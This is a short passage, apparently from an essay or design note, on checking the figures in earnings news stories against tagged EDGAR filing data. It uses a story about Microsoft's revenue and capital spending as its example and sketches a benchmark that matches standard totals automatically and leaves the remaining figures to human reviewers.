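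Stories about earnings should be easier, because they name the company and usually the period. A program could skip the attribution and compare the story's numbers directly with the tagged data on EDGAR. It could probably match the $92.3 billion of revenue in Herrera's story about Microsoft. The $45.2 billion of capital spending would be harder, because it doesn't match the line in the cash-flow statement. A figure from an unnamed source may have no filing behind it. A benchmark could reasonably match standard totals automatically and leave the remaining figures to people, with "no filing found" as an allowed result.
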